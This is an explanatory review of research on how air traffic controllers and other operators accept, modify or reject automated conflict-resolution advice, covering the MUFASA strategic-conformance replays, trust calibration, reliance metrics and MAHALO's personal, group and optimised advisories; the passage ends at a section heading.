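# When operators accept automated advice that differs from their own choice, and how they react when it fails

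## How an operator decides on a proposed action, and how researchers measure it

Operators are trained people who control a system in real time, such as air traffic controllers, train dispatchers, power grid control room engineers, ship's officers and pilots. Software has long shown them what is happening, and increasingly it also proposes what to do next. An advisory is a specific proposed action that the operator may accept, change or reject, and it often differs from what the operator had in mind.

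In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of experts examined some of the first advisory systems to reach working airports and saw a real possibility that controllers would at first mistrust advice that differed substantially from their normal way of working. A more relaxed view, outcome-based acceptance, is that operators mostly care about results and will accept a proposal that solves the problem, whether or not they would have chosen it. Do operators turn down proposals that would have worked? How do they react when a proposal fails and nobody explains why? Does knowing the job well help them tell good advice from bad, or does it mostly make them surer of their own way of doing things?

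### From a problem to a response

The National Research Council panel describes the core of a controller's job as keeping traffic flowing while keeping aircraft far enough apart. The smallest permitted distance, called the separation minimum, is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for aircraft at cruising height. A conflict occurs when two aircraft are going to come closer than that, and a resolution is any action that removes the conflict.

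*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems in power grids and railways. A grid operator has to relieve an overloaded line before it sets off a chain of failures. A train dispatcher reroutes and reschedules trains after a delay or a blocked track. Both have a great many possible actions and little time to compare them. In air traffic, at least, the people, not the software, are ultimately responsible for safety.

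Some proposals leave more to the operator than others. COMPAS, a German system in service at Frankfurt from 1991, put one of four letters beside each arriving aircraft: X meant hurry it by up to two minutes, O meant do nothing, R meant delay it by up to four minutes, and H meant hold it for longer. The controller decided how to produce the delay. The descent advisor, an American system of the same period, proposed the instruction itself, such as a descent to a particular altitude.

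A controller can accept, modify, reject or ignore an instruction like that. Ignored advice is difficult for researchers to measure because it may leave no trace. The 1998 panel reported no failures of the American system's advice in operational trials, but acknowledged that controllers might have ignored some bad advice.

Advice that a controller modifies is hard to classify as accepted or rejected. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, a simulator study by Westin, Borst and colleagues with Italian and Swedish controllers, distinguished degrees of modification. A controller could "nudge" an advised heading by, for example, five degrees, "adjust" it by turning left instead of right, or "change" it to a climb or descent. In each case, the controller still moved the aircraft that the software had chosen. Only the Swedish controllers had a reject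 button, which let them move the other aircraft instead. A turn opposite to the advised direction could therefore count as weak acceptance or as rejection, depending on how the researcher defines them.

### Two turns that both work

A small example shows why a competent controller would turn the other way. Two aircraft are at the same altitude, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). One flies east and the other north, and each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. Both will reach it in five minutes, so their closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance between them if neither changes course or speed, is zero.

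The CPA depends on two things, the position of one aircraft relative to the other and its velocity relative to the other. Call these **p** and **v**. Then:

time to CPA = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

distance at CPA = |**p** × **v**| / |**v**|

For **p** = (a, b) and **v** = (c, d), the dot product **p** · **v** is ac + bd, the cross product **p** × **v** is ad − bc, and |**v**| is the length of **v**. A negative time means the closest approach has already happened. Current work on en-route control uses the same calculation. For example, *Solution space path planning* (2026) counts a predicted distance below 5 miles as a conflict.

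Measuring miles east and miles north, the northbound aircraft starts at (40, −40) relative to the eastbound one. Now the controller turns the eastbound aircraft by 15 degrees, one way or the other:

| | No turn | 15° right | 15° left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound aircraft's velocity | (8, 0) | (7.73, −2.07) | (7.73, 2.07) |
| Relative velocity **v** | (−8, 8) | (−7.73, 10.07) | (−7.73, 5.93) |
| Time to CPA | 5.0 min | 4.4 min | 5.8 min |
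| Distance at CPA | 0 | 7.4 miles | 7.4 miles |
| Eastbound aircraft passes | collision | behind | in front |

For the right turn, the cross product is 40 × 10.07 − 40 × 7.73, or about 94, and dividing by the relative speed of 12.7 gives 7.4 miles. For the left turn, the cross product is about 72 and the relative speed is 9.7, which also gives 7.4 miles. The results match because, when the two speeds are equal, a 15-degree turn in either direction rotates the relative velocity by half as much, 7.5 degrees. The aircraft start 56.6 miles apart, so the distance in both cases is 56.6 × sin 7.5°, or 7.4 miles.

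One controller can turn the aircraft right and another can turn it left, and both solve the problem with more than two miles to spare. The plain CPA distance is the same for both turns. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them with a signed version of the distance, which here is −7.4 for passing behind and +7.4 for passing in front.

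That doesn't make the choice a matter of taste. Suppose the eastbound aircraft actually flies at 7.5 miles a minute instead of 8. Passing behind now gives 8.8 miles, and passing in front gives barely 5.0. If it flies faster than expected, the advantage goes the other way. Controllers can also differ about the margin itself: a turn of about 10 degrees would just meet the minimum, while someone who likes to see 10 miles between aircraft would want about 20 degrees. (All of this assumes instant turns and no wind or other traffic, which no real controller gets to assume.)

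Controllers differ in how they solve the same conflict. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) gave fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same right-angle conflict four times, with other traffic scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. Seven controllers consistently steered one aircraft behind the other, four consistently steered one in front, and three did each twice. Experienced controllers were more consistent than trainees, but they still didn't agree with each other on whether to steer behind or in front. An advisory to pass behind would have matched the habit of seven controllers and gone against that of four. Strategic conformance is how well an advisory matches the individual's own way of solving the problem, and experimenters can vary it.

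### Acceptance, agreement and trust

Studies measure acceptance, agreement and trust separately. Acceptance is whether operators carry out the advice, agreement is how much they say they agree with it, and trust is what they expect of the system. For example, a controller who would have turned an aircraft left might get an advisory to turn it right. She is busy and the advice is safe, so she carries it out. Afterwards she rates her agreement with it at 40 out of 100, but she still expects the system to be right next time.

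There is some evidence that operators can accept advice without agreeing with it. In the 2015 experiments, Westin and colleagues recorded acceptance as yes or no and agreement on a scale from 1 to 100. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories. In the questionnaire afterwards, two of six respondents agreed with the statement that they had accepted advisories without agreeing with them. This evidence is thin, and it does not fit well with the agreement ratings taken during the simulation, which were generally high. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so accepting nearly everything may have been a sensible way to get through the session.

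Trust is less directly tied to what the operator does. The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep operators from using a tool they trust, for example when they have no time to set it up or when using it takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

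*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what an operator will do with the next advisory.

Designers want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See give examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

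Besides calibration, the match between a person's overall trust and the system's capability, Lee and See describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system rather than the whole. Suppose a conflict-solving tool is excellent for aircraft in level flight and poor for aircraft that are climbing. A controller who always trusts it a fair amount could be well calibrated on average but would trust it too little for level aircraft and too much for climbing ones.

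### Right and wrong advice, accepted or rejected

The most common measure in this field is the acceptance rate, but on its own it is a very poor measure of judgement. If a system issues 100 advisories, 90 right and 10 wrong, an operator who accepts only the right ones has an acceptance rate of 90%. So does an operator who pays no attention and accepts 90 at random, which on average means 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones.

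To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right, and then count four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with 240 ordinary people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw a plain display with only the AI's verdict. Others saw a full display that added one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, each with a written explanation. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions, first for the plain display and then for the full one.

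| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good advice used: 50.8%, then 58.0% | Under-reliance: 24.2%, then 17.0% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 14.1%, then 16.1% | Error caught: 10.9%, then 8.9% |

With the full display, people made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8%. Nearly all of this improvement came from following the advice more often (74% of the time, up from 65%), which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right. Someone who accepted advice at random at those two rates would have been correct about 62% and 57% of the time. A participant who followed all the advice would have caught none of its errors but still been correct 75% of the time, more often than either group.

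These participants were car buyers with nothing at stake, so the percentages can't be used to predict what controllers would do, but the same method of counting can be used with controllers. Other studies also rarely use professionals. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

Counting the four outcomes doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision, because a person who follows good advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Researchers can address this by recording the person's own choice first and looking only at cases where it differed from the advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), researchers calculated acceptance this way, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where they had no record of a first choice, they estimated the effect by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. *Measuring and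 mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two related measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the advised one. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it, so a controller who planned a 20-degree turn, saw 10 degrees advised and ordered 15 would have a weight of one half. The weight of advice suits control rooms rather well because it includes partial shifts towards the advice.

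Operators may respond to advice very differently in their third month with a system than in their first week. They can come to accept everything, tire of alerts and stop reading them, or gradually learn when the advice is good. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 took any account of such changes. A simulator session of an hour or two mostly captures first reactions.

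The hardest part in a control room may be deciding which decisions count as right. For a used car, a panel of three experts decided. For the two crossing aircraft, both turns keep the separation minimum, so a controller who rejects one in favour of the other has made no error, even though a simple count would record a refusal of good advice. Expert assessors also care how a result was achieved. In one trial, they rated AI agents unsatisfactory on safety although the agents had kept the aircraft apart.

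## Controllers offered their own earlier solutions as if a machine had made them

Researchers can't easily tell whether controllers dislike advice because it differs from their own plan, since advice that differs may also be worse. Designers had already built tools around controllers' general habits, but they couldn't guarantee that a tool would solve a particular conflict as a given controller would. The European project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation, SESAR being the programme to modernise Europe's air traffic management) avoided this problem by using no conflict-solving software. Its researchers recorded how each controller solved a conflict by hand, and weeks later showed the controller the same solution, presented as a machine's advice.

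### How the replays worked

Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes the experiment in full. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average age of 31 and an average of two and a half years' experience. Twelve worked on en-route traffic, three were about to finish their en-route training, and one worked in a tower.

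Each controller managed a square of airspace 50 nautical miles across for two minutes at a time, with the simulator running at four times normal speed. Controllers had to prevent conflicts and send each aircraft towards its exit point. All aircraft flew at the same fixed altitude, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. Clicking on an aircraft displayed a ring around it, with the headings that would lead to a conflict in red or yellow. The ring was a simplified version of the Solution Space Diagram, a display under development at Delft.

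Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, and the other traffic was there as a distraction. The controllers would meet that conflict several times, so the researchers had to disguise it. As Borst, Westin and Hilburn describe in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, they rotated the whole sector and renamed its exit points, which changed how the traffic looked but kept every angle and distance. The final experiment had four basic scenarios, each in four versions.

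Borst and colleagues also report a trial of an early version with three retired controllers and two aerospace students. The students kept all aircraft separated, while the controllers lost separation in half of their scenarios. This difference is weak evidence because only five people took part and the controllers had a lower-resolution screen. But the controllers also doubted that the ring was accurate or useful, and the researchers suspected that they were relying on their own judgement instead.

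In the first week of the main experiment, the controllers solved the conflicts by hand. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the solutions into advisories. In the fourth week, the controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories were conformal, which meant they matched the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict. The other half, called non-conformal, came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict in a different but workable way. For example, a controller who had turned one aircraft to the right might get a non-conformal advisory to slow down the other one.

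Controllers had 15 seconds, equal to a minute of traffic at that speed, to accept or reject an advisory. If they rejected it, they could solve the conflict however they liked. An unanswered advisory took effect automatically under one setting and lapsed under the other, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the researchers combined the two settings. After each scenario, controllers rated their agreement with the advisory. In later interviews, they said they hadn't recognised the conformal advisories as their own solutions.

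### Familiar solutions did better

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported that controllers accepted conformal advisories more often, agreed with them more and answered them faster. The table shows how large the differences were, using figures from Westin. It splits the same 512 advisories by whether they matched the controller's own solution, and separately by how complex the traffic was.

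| | Conformal | Non-conformal | Complex traffic | Simple traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

The agreement figures are standard deviations above or below the average rating. Both differences in acceptance were statistically significant (p = .005 for conformance and .004 for complexity).

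Controllers rejected 111 of the 256 solutions that came from colleagues, even though all the advisories would have solved the conflict and the researchers had told them so. If controllers cared only about the result, they should have accepted both kinds of advisory equally often. The researchers also told them that an advisory might not be the best solution and encouraged them to look for one they preferred, which may have increased rejections. But the same instructions covered both kinds, so they don't explain the gap in acceptance.

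Controllers took 4.4 seconds to accept a conformal advisory and 5.0 seconds to accept a non-conformal one, which was a colleague's solution. The difference suggests that they were looking at what the advisories proposed, because someone who pressed "accept" without reading would have no reason to take longer over the non-conformal ones.

Traffic complexity made about as much difference as conformance did. The complex scenarios had 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and the simple ones had 3 to 8. Westin offers two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The first is that controllers under time pressure stopped evaluating the advisories too early and accepted them. The second is that they evaluated the advisories adequately in both conditions, but had time to try something else in simple traffic.

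Controllers accepted more advisories of both kinds in complex traffic than in simple traffic, but they still accepted conformal advisories more often than non-conformal ones. This difference in acceptance was, if anything, slightly larger in complex traffic. The difference in agreement ratings shrank, from 0.61 in simple traffic to 0.33 in complex traffic, which may suggest that controllers care less whose solution they are shown when they are busy, but this change was only borderline significant (p = .095).

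A more awkward problem with the comparison is that a colleague's "different" solution may often have been one that most controllers would have avoided. The conflicts were lopsided, so some solutions were better than others on measures like extra distance flown. In one of the four conflicts, controllers sent the same aircraft through first in 94% of their manual solutions.

Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict in one way and four in another, and that all of them, regardless of their own choice, accept the popular solution 80% of the time and the unpopular one 50% of the time. The conformal advisories then consist of 12 popular solutions and four unpopular ones, and controllers accept 72.5% of them. The non-conformal advisories consist of 12 unpopular solutions and four popular ones, and controllers accept 57.5%. These made-up numbers are close to the real results, even though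 nobody in the example prefers a solution because it is their own. The averages alone therefore can't rule out that controllers rejected some non-conformal advisories because the solutions were worse, rather than because they were different.

### Controllers who disagreed with themselves

The controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions, which they had produced three weeks earlier. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page for the follow-up project, gives the number as 61 of 256 (23.8%). Westin counts 64 (25%), which fits the acceptance rate in the table.

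If controllers reject about 64 of every 256 advisories even when these match their own solutions, then 64 of the 111 rejections of colleagues' solutions can be explained without a mismatch. The mismatch accounts for at most the other 47, or 18% of the non-conformal advisories.

Some of the supposed replays may not have been a close match. Westin and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the conformal advisories in the Irish experiment were a mixture of exact copies and averages of what the controller had done across the repetitions. Rejection times also raise doubts. Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a non-conformal advisory and 6.0 seconds to reject a conformal one, although the researchers had expected them to reject non-conformal advisories quickly because a poor match should be easy to spot. Westin suspects that some of the rejected "conformal" advisories were worse matches than the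 average non-conformal one. For instance, a controller who had seen her first attempt work out badly might remember it as a mistake.

The follow-up, in Sweden, tested three possible reasons for the rejections with the fourteen controllers whose habits in a right-angle conflict were described earlier. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one time to the next. They might judge the same advice differently depending on whether they believe it came from a person or a machine, which is called source bias. Or the display might not have shown them enough to understand what the advisory was for.

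The researchers again recorded solutions first and offered them as advice later, but ran the simulator at twice normal speed instead of four times. They also used a symmetrical conflict, like the earlier example of two crossing aircraft, in which neither aircraft was the obvious one to turn. This made the popularity problem much smaller, although passing behind still added less distance than passing in front.

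### What counts as the same solution

Whether a controller is consistent depends on when two solutions count as the same, and Westin and colleagues found four ways to decide that. In the earlier example of the eastbound and northbound aircraft, a controller might turn the eastbound aircraft right, so that it passes behind the northbound one. At other times she might turn the northbound aircraft right, so that it passes in front of the eastbound one, or left, so that it passes behind.

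| What has to match | Eastbound turns right | Northbound turns right | Northbound turns left | Consistent controllers in Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft instructed | One | One | One | 8 of 14 |
| First aircraft turned, and direction | Eastbound, right | Northbound, right | Northbound, left | 3 of 14 |
| Which aircraft crosses first | Northbound | Northbound | Eastbound | 8 of 14 |
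| Where the first aircraft instructed passes | Behind | In front | Behind | 11 of 14 |

This controller chose the same solution all three times under the first definition, but three different solutions under the second. If the order of crossing matters, her first two solutions are the same and the third is different. If she thinks in terms of "put it behind", her first and third solutions are the same, although they produce opposite traffic patterns.

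The last column counts controllers who did the same thing in at least three of four repetitions. The count ranges from three to eleven of the fourteen controllers, depending on how "the same thing" is defined. The definition can also reverse a comparison between groups. All five experienced controllers were consistent in where the first aircraft passes, compared with six of the nine trainees. Only two experienced controllers were consistent in the number of aircraft they instructed, compared with six trainees.

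No single definition of consistency worked best for every conflict. When Westin went back to the Irish recordings, 15 of the 16 controllers were consistent about which aircraft crossed first in one conflict, but only eight were consistent about passing behind or in front. In another conflict, seven were consistent about which aircraft crossed first and ten about passing behind or in front. Controllers were least consistent about the details. The 63 usable recordings of the second conflict contained 32 different combinations of aircraft, type of instruction and direction, and only one controller was consistent on all three.

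This makes it less strange that controllers rejected their own solutions. An advisory has to specify which aircraft to turn, in which direction and by how much. Controllers were fairly consistent in their broad aims but not in these details, so a replay could match what a controller did in the first week and differ from what she would do in the fourth. Westin and colleagues concluded that this variation could have caused the rejections, but they didn't show that it had.

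It may also explain why matching made no visible difference to the experienced Swedish controllers. Westin illustrates a non-conformal advisory with a controller who always turns aircraft A right to go behind B, but is advised to turn B left to go behind A. A controller whose rule is "turn one behind the other" would hardly see that as a mismatch. Four of the five experienced controllers consistently put the first aircraft they instructed behind the other, so some advisories labelled non-conformal may have looked familiar to them.

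Controllers' stated preferences don't reliably match what they do. After the simulation, the researchers showed the Swedish participants the planned conflict and asked how they would solve it. Seven of the fourteen had consistently made one aircraft pass behind the other. No participant said they would do that, and four said they would do the reverse. A personal profile based on interviews would have been wrong for some of these controllers.

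Still, controllers who rated themselves as more consistent tended to be more consistent about passing behind or in front (Kendall's tau = .49, a moderate rank correlation, p = .05).

### The same advice from a person and a machine

The five experienced controllers took part in the test for source bias. In one session, the researchers told them that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories. In the other, they said automation had made them. A label in the advisory window repeated the supposed source. The solutions were the same in both sessions.

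Earlier research suggested that people expect more from automation than from a person before they use it, but lose more trust in it after an error. Most of those studies tested students or other novices. The researchers expected the controllers to trust the automated source more.

The ratings, however, favoured the human. The controllers marked their preference on a line with "human" at one end and "automation" at the other. They leaned towards the human by 19% on whose solutions were more like their own, 8.6% on efficiency, 6.6% on safety and 7.6% on whom they would rather work with again. They rated the automation as riskier (by 10.8%) and harder to work with (by 10%).

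The preferences were small and came from only five controllers. Two of them gave neutral answers to every question, so the other three produced the whole difference. When the controllers rated each source separately on a standard trust questionnaire, their answers hardly differed. The preference appeared only when they compared the two sources directly.

Source bias had almost no chance to show in these controllers' decisions, because they accepted 19 of 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a conformal advisory labelled as automation, but a single rejection is too little evidence to infer machine bias. With acceptance this high, the experiment couldn't show whether source bias had contributed to the rejections in Ireland.

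### A fuller display for trainees

The experiment with the nine trainees tested the third explanation. In one session they used the ring from the Irish experiment, which shows the blocked headings at an aircraft's current speed. In the other they used a fuller version, which shows the blocked combinations of heading and speed as triangles. The triangles showed trainees which aircraft was causing a problem and whether changing speed would help.

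The trainees said the triangles made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution, but also made the display more cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display. The fuller display showed more about the traffic, but neither version explained why the adviser had picked one solution over another, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether that kind of explanation would change acceptance.

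The trainees accepted 77.8% of conformal advisories (14 of 18) and 66.7% of non-conformal ones (12 of 18). Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, report that this difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few advisories. A gap as wide as the Irish one would have meant a difference of about three advisories instead of two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect was smaller than in Ireland, the same or absent. The 2015 paper calls the difference much smaller than before, while Westin and colleagues in 2016 describe the degree of acceptance as similar to that in earlier studies.

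The display may also have changed which advisories matched the trainees' preferences. All the trainees had recorded their solutions with the simpler ring, and they tended to use speed changes more often with the triangles. A turn that suited a trainee in the first week may have looked clumsy once she could see that slowing the aircraft would work. With the triangles, the trainees gave their highest agreement ratings to non-conformal advisories. Westin concludes that changing the display could make a personal profile out of date.

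### Why five controllers accepted almost everything

The researchers told all three groups that every advisory would solve the conflict. The experienced controllers accepted nearly all of the advisories, but the Irish controllers accepted 66% and the Swedish trainees 72%. The promise alone therefore can't explain the experienced controllers' response, which is weaker evidence than it seems that operators take whatever works.

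The easier conditions in Sweden don't explain it either. The five had 30 seconds to respond instead of 15, a slower simulator and a conflict with no obvious best solution, but so did the trainees, who rejected 10 of 36. The remaining possible explanations are experience, the human and automation labels, and which five people took part. Each of them answered only four advisories, and one person's decision to accept everything would add four acceptances at once, so the 20 responses are closer to five data points than twenty.

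There are some signs that they were going along with the experiment. Two said they had accepted advisories without agreeing with them, and one wrote that they had followed all the suggestions and had no reason to distrust them. Westin also seems to report, in a loosely worded sentence, that none of the five inspected the conflict before accepting.

The timing may have helped. The experienced controllers saw each advisory 20 seconds into the scenario. When working by hand, they had first acted after 53 seconds on average, and never before 32. The researchers wanted the advice to arrive before a controller had settled on a solution, so that she would question the advice instead of her own decision. As a result, she might not yet have had a plan for the advice to contradict.

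Accepting everything can be a sensible way to learn about a new tool. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some students usually followed a diagnostic aid, even though it was wrong in 20% of cases. The experimenter suggested that they were trying to find out how reliable the aid was without mixing in their own mistakes. The Swedish controllers may have been doing the same, being polite to the researchers, or taking a safe solution that saved them some work. Any of these reasons would lead them to accept nearly every advisory, and an experiment in which every advisory was safe can't show which one applied.

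The Irish experiment provides stronger evidence than the Swedish project, with 512 advisories and a clear difference between the two kinds of advisory. It counts against the idea that operators will accept any proposal that solves the problem, although the mix of popular and unpopular solutions makes the size of the effect uncertain. The Swedish results are compatible with a strong preference for familiar advice, a weak one or none.

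### Starting with a match and moving away from it

Westin and colleagues noted that controllers may not use a new advisory system until they trust it, and may not trust it until they have used it for a while. The researchers proposed that the system begin with advice that matches each controller's own way of working. As controllers came to trust and use it, the system could gradually move towards better solutions and become something like a trainer.

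The Irish results give some support to the first step, but the second is a guess. Controllers in these experiments received matching and non-matching advice in the same sessions, so none of them got used to matching advice before it changed. Acceptance might hold up after the change because the controller has learned that the system is reliable. It might also drop as soon as the advice became unfamiliar, in which case the months of matching would only have postponed the problem.

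The main objection is that a system that copies a controller will copy her mistakes, and Westin and colleagues concede that this will sometimes happen. In the earlier example with the crossing aircraft, passing in front left barely 5 miles between them if the eastbound aircraft flew slightly slower than expected. If a controller habitually turned that aircraft in front with no more room than that, a system built on her record would recommend the same thin margin, and she would be less likely than anyone to question it.

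Westin raises the related ethical concern that advice matching a controller's own solutions can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. Controllers could then come to trust a system that is no better at the job than they are, which would make calibrated trust harder to achieve.

Westin also distinguishes between matching a controller's solution and matching the way she reaches it, which could reduce the copying problem. Copying the solution may be good enough where there is no agreed best answer, as in many air traffic conflicts. Where there is an objective standard, the system could learn how the controller weighs things like delay and safety margin, and apply those weights more reliably than she does on a busy day. But the system has to infer her reasoning from her actions. Two controllers can order the same turn for different reasons, and the Swedish participants'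 own accounts of what they would do were a poor guide to what they had done.

Even an adviser that got this right would have to fit into a team. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, which is easier if they solve conflicts similarly. Their training tries to make their working styles more alike, and a personal adviser would work against that by helping each controller keep their own style.

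## Advice from a learning system: personal, group and optimised solutions

MUFASA could replay controllers' solutions only because they had already solved the same conflicts by hand. A working adviser has to handle new conflicts, so it needs either a model of how controllers solve them or its own standard for choosing solutions. MAHALO (Modern ATM [air traffic management] via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a European project that ended in 2022, tried both approaches with experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden.

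According to the European Commission's project summary, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* (CORDIS), the researchers began by asking whether automation should match the human, be transparent to the human, or both. Transparency is how much a system shows of what it is doing and why. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) nicknames the four combinations. An adviser that does strange things is "stupid" if it doesn't show why and "peculiar" if it does. One that does the right thing is "confusing" without an explanation and "perfect" with one. The researchers expected transparency to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done.

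### Three ways to produce an advisory

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic scenarios repeated six times each. Every scenario had one pair of aircraft at the same altitude on course to collide, with up to 22 aircraft in the sector. The main experiment followed six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden. It used only scenario A, where the tracks met at 68 degrees, and scenario B, where they met at 134 degrees.

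For the group advice, the researchers trained a neural network on images of the Solution Space Diagram, the display of safe and blocked headings that MUFASA had used in simplified form. The network matched each image to one of sixteen ranges of heading change, such as a turn of 11 to 15 degrees. In Italy, they trained it on 720 solutions by Italian controllers. In Sweden, they used 1,296 solutions, including the same 720, so more than half of the solutions behind the Swedish "group" advice were Italian.

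The researchers had planned to train the same kind of network separately for each controller, but 36 examples per person were too few. Instead, they built MAHALO's personal advice without a learning system, using consistent patterns they found in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Linköping University, one of the partners, calls this conventional data analysis.

The optimised advice came from two combined methods and did not use controllers' solutions. The first was an older geometric method, in which aircraft repel each other like electric charges while the destination attracts them. The second was reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The learning part chose how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act. Its score rewarded keeping aircraft away from each other and close to their planned routes.

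The researchers gave this software different options in the two countries, and its advice was very different. In Italy, its advice targeted a CPA of 6.6 nautical miles in scenario A and 7.7 in scenario B, turned an aircraft by about 15 degrees, and appeared after 20 seconds. In Sweden, its advice targeted 10.7 and 10.5 nautical miles and appeared after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal advice.

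A little geometry shows how much this matters. Suppose two aircraft are flying at equal speeds on a collision course, and one of them turns by an angle δ when they are a distance R apart. As in the earlier example, the relative velocity rotates by half the turn, so:

distance at CPA = R × sin(δ/2)

If the aircraft are 50 miles apart, a 15-degree turn gives 6.5 miles of separation. A separation of 10.5 miles requires a 24-degree turn at that distance, or a 41-degree turn if the controller waits until the aircraft are 30 miles apart. The Swedish adviser's later timing and wider margin would both tend to require bigger turns.

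### What controllers saw and could do

In the main experiment, a software agent handled the routine work, such as accepting aircraft into the sector and clearing them to climb. When it detected the conflict, it advised a new heading for one aircraft. The simplest of three displays showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third also added a short text that explained the solution and gave its target CPA.

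Controllers could accept the heading or nudge, adjust or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it. Italian controllers could not respond that the software had picked the wrong aircraft, so their responses probably understate disagreement. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally appreciated flexibility in responding to advice, and argue that it is worth having even if a controller sometimes makes an optimal solution worse.

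After each response, the simulator paused while the controller rated how much she agreed with the advisory, how well she understood it and how closely it resembled her own solution. The researchers also recorded how much she had changed the separation. For example, if the advisory aimed for 7 miles and her version gave 9, the change was 2 miles.

Each controller worked through 18 runs, one for every combination of scenario, type of advice and display. Westin and colleagues excluded two people with faulty data, which left 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Those in Italy had an average of 21 years of experience and those in Sweden had 16.5, compared with two and a half years in the Irish experiment.

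### No type of advice won everywhere

The table gives the pattern for each scenario. The last column shows the average change to the advised separation, in nautical miles.

| | Usually accepted as given | Often altered | Agreement | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal, group | Optimised highest | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy, B | No clear difference | No clear difference | Varied with the display | No clear difference |
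| Sweden, A | Personal | Group, optimised | Group lowest | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal, group | Optimised | Optimised lowest | Optimised changed most |

In Italian scenario A, controllers preferred optimised advice, which used no information about them, to advice based on their own solutions. Their agreement ratings were significantly higher for optimised advice than for personal advice (p = .028) or group advice (p = .021). The evidence from acceptance is weaker, because the differences were in the same direction but narrowly missed the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple comparisons.

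This looks like a clear defeat for personalisation until one reads the similarity ratings. With the plain display, the Italians rated the personal advice in scenario A as *less* like their own solution than the optimised advice. Advice that its supposed owner doesn't recognise isn't a good test of whether people prefer their own way of working. In Swedish scenario A, where controllers did find the personal advice more like their own solution than the group advice, they usually accepted it unchanged. (Similarity ratings have their own problem, because a controller who likes an advisory may be more inclined to say she would have done the same.)

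The personal advice had a weak basis because most controllers had been inconsistent. A few turned the same aircraft behind the other in all six repetitions and left about the same distance each time, but most varied the aircraft, the direction and the distance. With only six examples and no stable habit to copy, the researchers partly chose the "personal" solution themselves. For some controllers, this solution was also similar to the group or optimised advice, which made the types of advice harder to compare.

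Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps make advice more acceptable, which is a stronger claim than the results allow. Personal advice did well in Sweden, but it did not get significantly higher agreement than both alternatives in any of the four scenarios. CORDIS's description of the effects as "not in a uniform direction" is closer to the data. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the project, lists reduced workload among the findings, but workload differed significantly in only one scenario, and no two types of advice differed reliably from each other in that scenario.

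### How much space to leave

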